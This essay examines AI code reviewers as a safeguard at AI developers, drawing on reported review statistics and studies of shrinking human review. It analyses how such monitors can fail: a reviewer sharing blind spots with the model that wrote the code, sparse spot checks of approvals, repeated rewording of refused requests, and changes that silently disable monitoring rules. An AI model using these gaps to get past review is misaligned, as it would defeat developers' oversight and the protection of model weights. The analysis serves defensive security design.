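An AI reviewer does not get tired after 60 requests, and it has no career to protect when the requester is a senior executive. It is also quick. According to Anthropic's figures for its own code, reported by InfoQ (2026), its review tool takes about 20 minutes per review on average. The tool found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 problems per change, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

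These figures come from a company that sells the tool. The low rate of incorrect findings means the tool raises few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many problems the tool misses. More usefully, Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Those bugs had got past the company's earlier checks, so catching a third of them is a real gain, although the rest would still have got through.

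### Flaws that two models share

Clinton prefers several AI reviewers with narrow tasks to one general reviewer, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots". He gives no measurement to support this. Separate tasks probably help, since a reviewer that looks only for leaked passwords is less likely to miss one while checking for other problems. But reviewers that run on the same model share any gaps left by its training.

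The problem is worse if the same model wrote the change. In an extreme case, a model recognizes 90% of dangerous flaws and never writes one that it recognizes. Every dangerous flaw in its code is then one it cannot recognize, so a reviewer running on the same model would catch none of them, even though it would catch 90% of a random set of flaws that people had planted as a test. A different model with the same test score but unrelated gaps would catch 90% of the flaws in the first model's code.

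Real models fall between these extremes, because they can spot some of their own mistakes on a second reading. A developer could measure how often its models miss the same flaws by collecting flaws that the writing model produced and people later discovered, then testing each reviewer on them. Anthropic already tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them, and has people confirm their comments until the reviewers are trusted. That is good practice, but changes invented by the security team may not resemble the flaws Claude leaves in its own code.

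Using another company's model would reduce the overlap, but an AI developer may not want to show a competitor the code that protects its weights. The developer could instead run a model with published weights on its own machines. That model might be a weaker reviewer overall but still catch flaws that the developer's own model misses.

An AI reviewer cannot lose its job or go to prison, so it deters a thief less than a human colleague would. It keeps a log, but people may never read it. If they check a random 5% of automatic approvals, a single dangerous change has a 95% chance of being missed. Checking risky changes more often helps only if the dangerous change looks risky. The check also comes after the approval, which may be too late if the engineer has already copied the weights.

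A requester may also be able to reword a refused request and try an AI reviewer again without embarrassment. If each new wording of a bad request has an independent 2% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A colleague would become suspicious long before the hundredth attempt. The software should therefore send a request to a person after the AI reviewer has refused it once or twice.

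### Twice as many changes

Companies are turning to AI reviewers largely because people cannot keep up with what agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 developers active in at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

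The number of human reviewers grew by half while the number of changes tripled, so each person had about twice as much to review. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

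The number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold, much faster than the percentage did, because the company now makes more changes. Out of every 100 changes before, about 11 had no human review. The company now makes about 310 changes for every 100 it made then, and 32% of them, or about 99, have no human review.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. He and his colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that many defects and incidents do not lead to reversals. The result is fairly reassuring about ordinary bugs, because customers complain about them and engineers undo the change.

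It is much weaker evidence about rare, dangerous changes. Suppose 1 in 10,000 changes used to do serious damage, and less thorough review has doubled that to 2 in 10,000. Even if engineers found and reversed every one, the share of changes reversed would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice amid ordinary monthly variation. A change that quietly turned off a monitoring rule might never be reversed, because no customer would complain. And because the company makes customer-support software, few of its changes can have resembled a change to a frontier model's safeguards.

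*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole difference. Developers may also apply stricter review to the private code that guards their weights.

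Developers do not always check what an AI reviewer writes. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39–46% of respondents used AI to generate review comments with a person involved, and 13–23% had it generate them autonomously. Interviews for the study suggested that developers may be turning to AI review because the number of code changes is growing.

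### Saving people for the decisions that matter

Asking a person to approve everything an agent does would make the problem worse. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", which is similar to the checking fatigue seen in hospitals. Attackers already exploit consent fatigue by sending someone login prompts until she accepts one.

A better approach, which NIST mentions, is to approve a plan for the agent's work in advance. Suppose an agent needs to test a model overnight. Two people could approve a plan that names the model and the servers, allows up to 200 test runs, ends at 8 a.m. and forbids copying the weights. Software would then enforce those limits on each request. If the agent asked for a full copy at 3 a.m., the software would block the request until two people had considered it. Google's check on programs works the same way.

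He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. An AI developer should still require human review for changes that loosen a safeguard or alter the list of approvers. An AI reviewer can help with these if it can block a change but its approval does not replace a person's. If a human reviewer catches 75% of bad changes and the AI reviewer catches half of the rest, together they stop 87.5%.

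The approval software should hide the AI reviewer's findings until the human reviewer has recorded his own, so that the AI's findings don't influence his.
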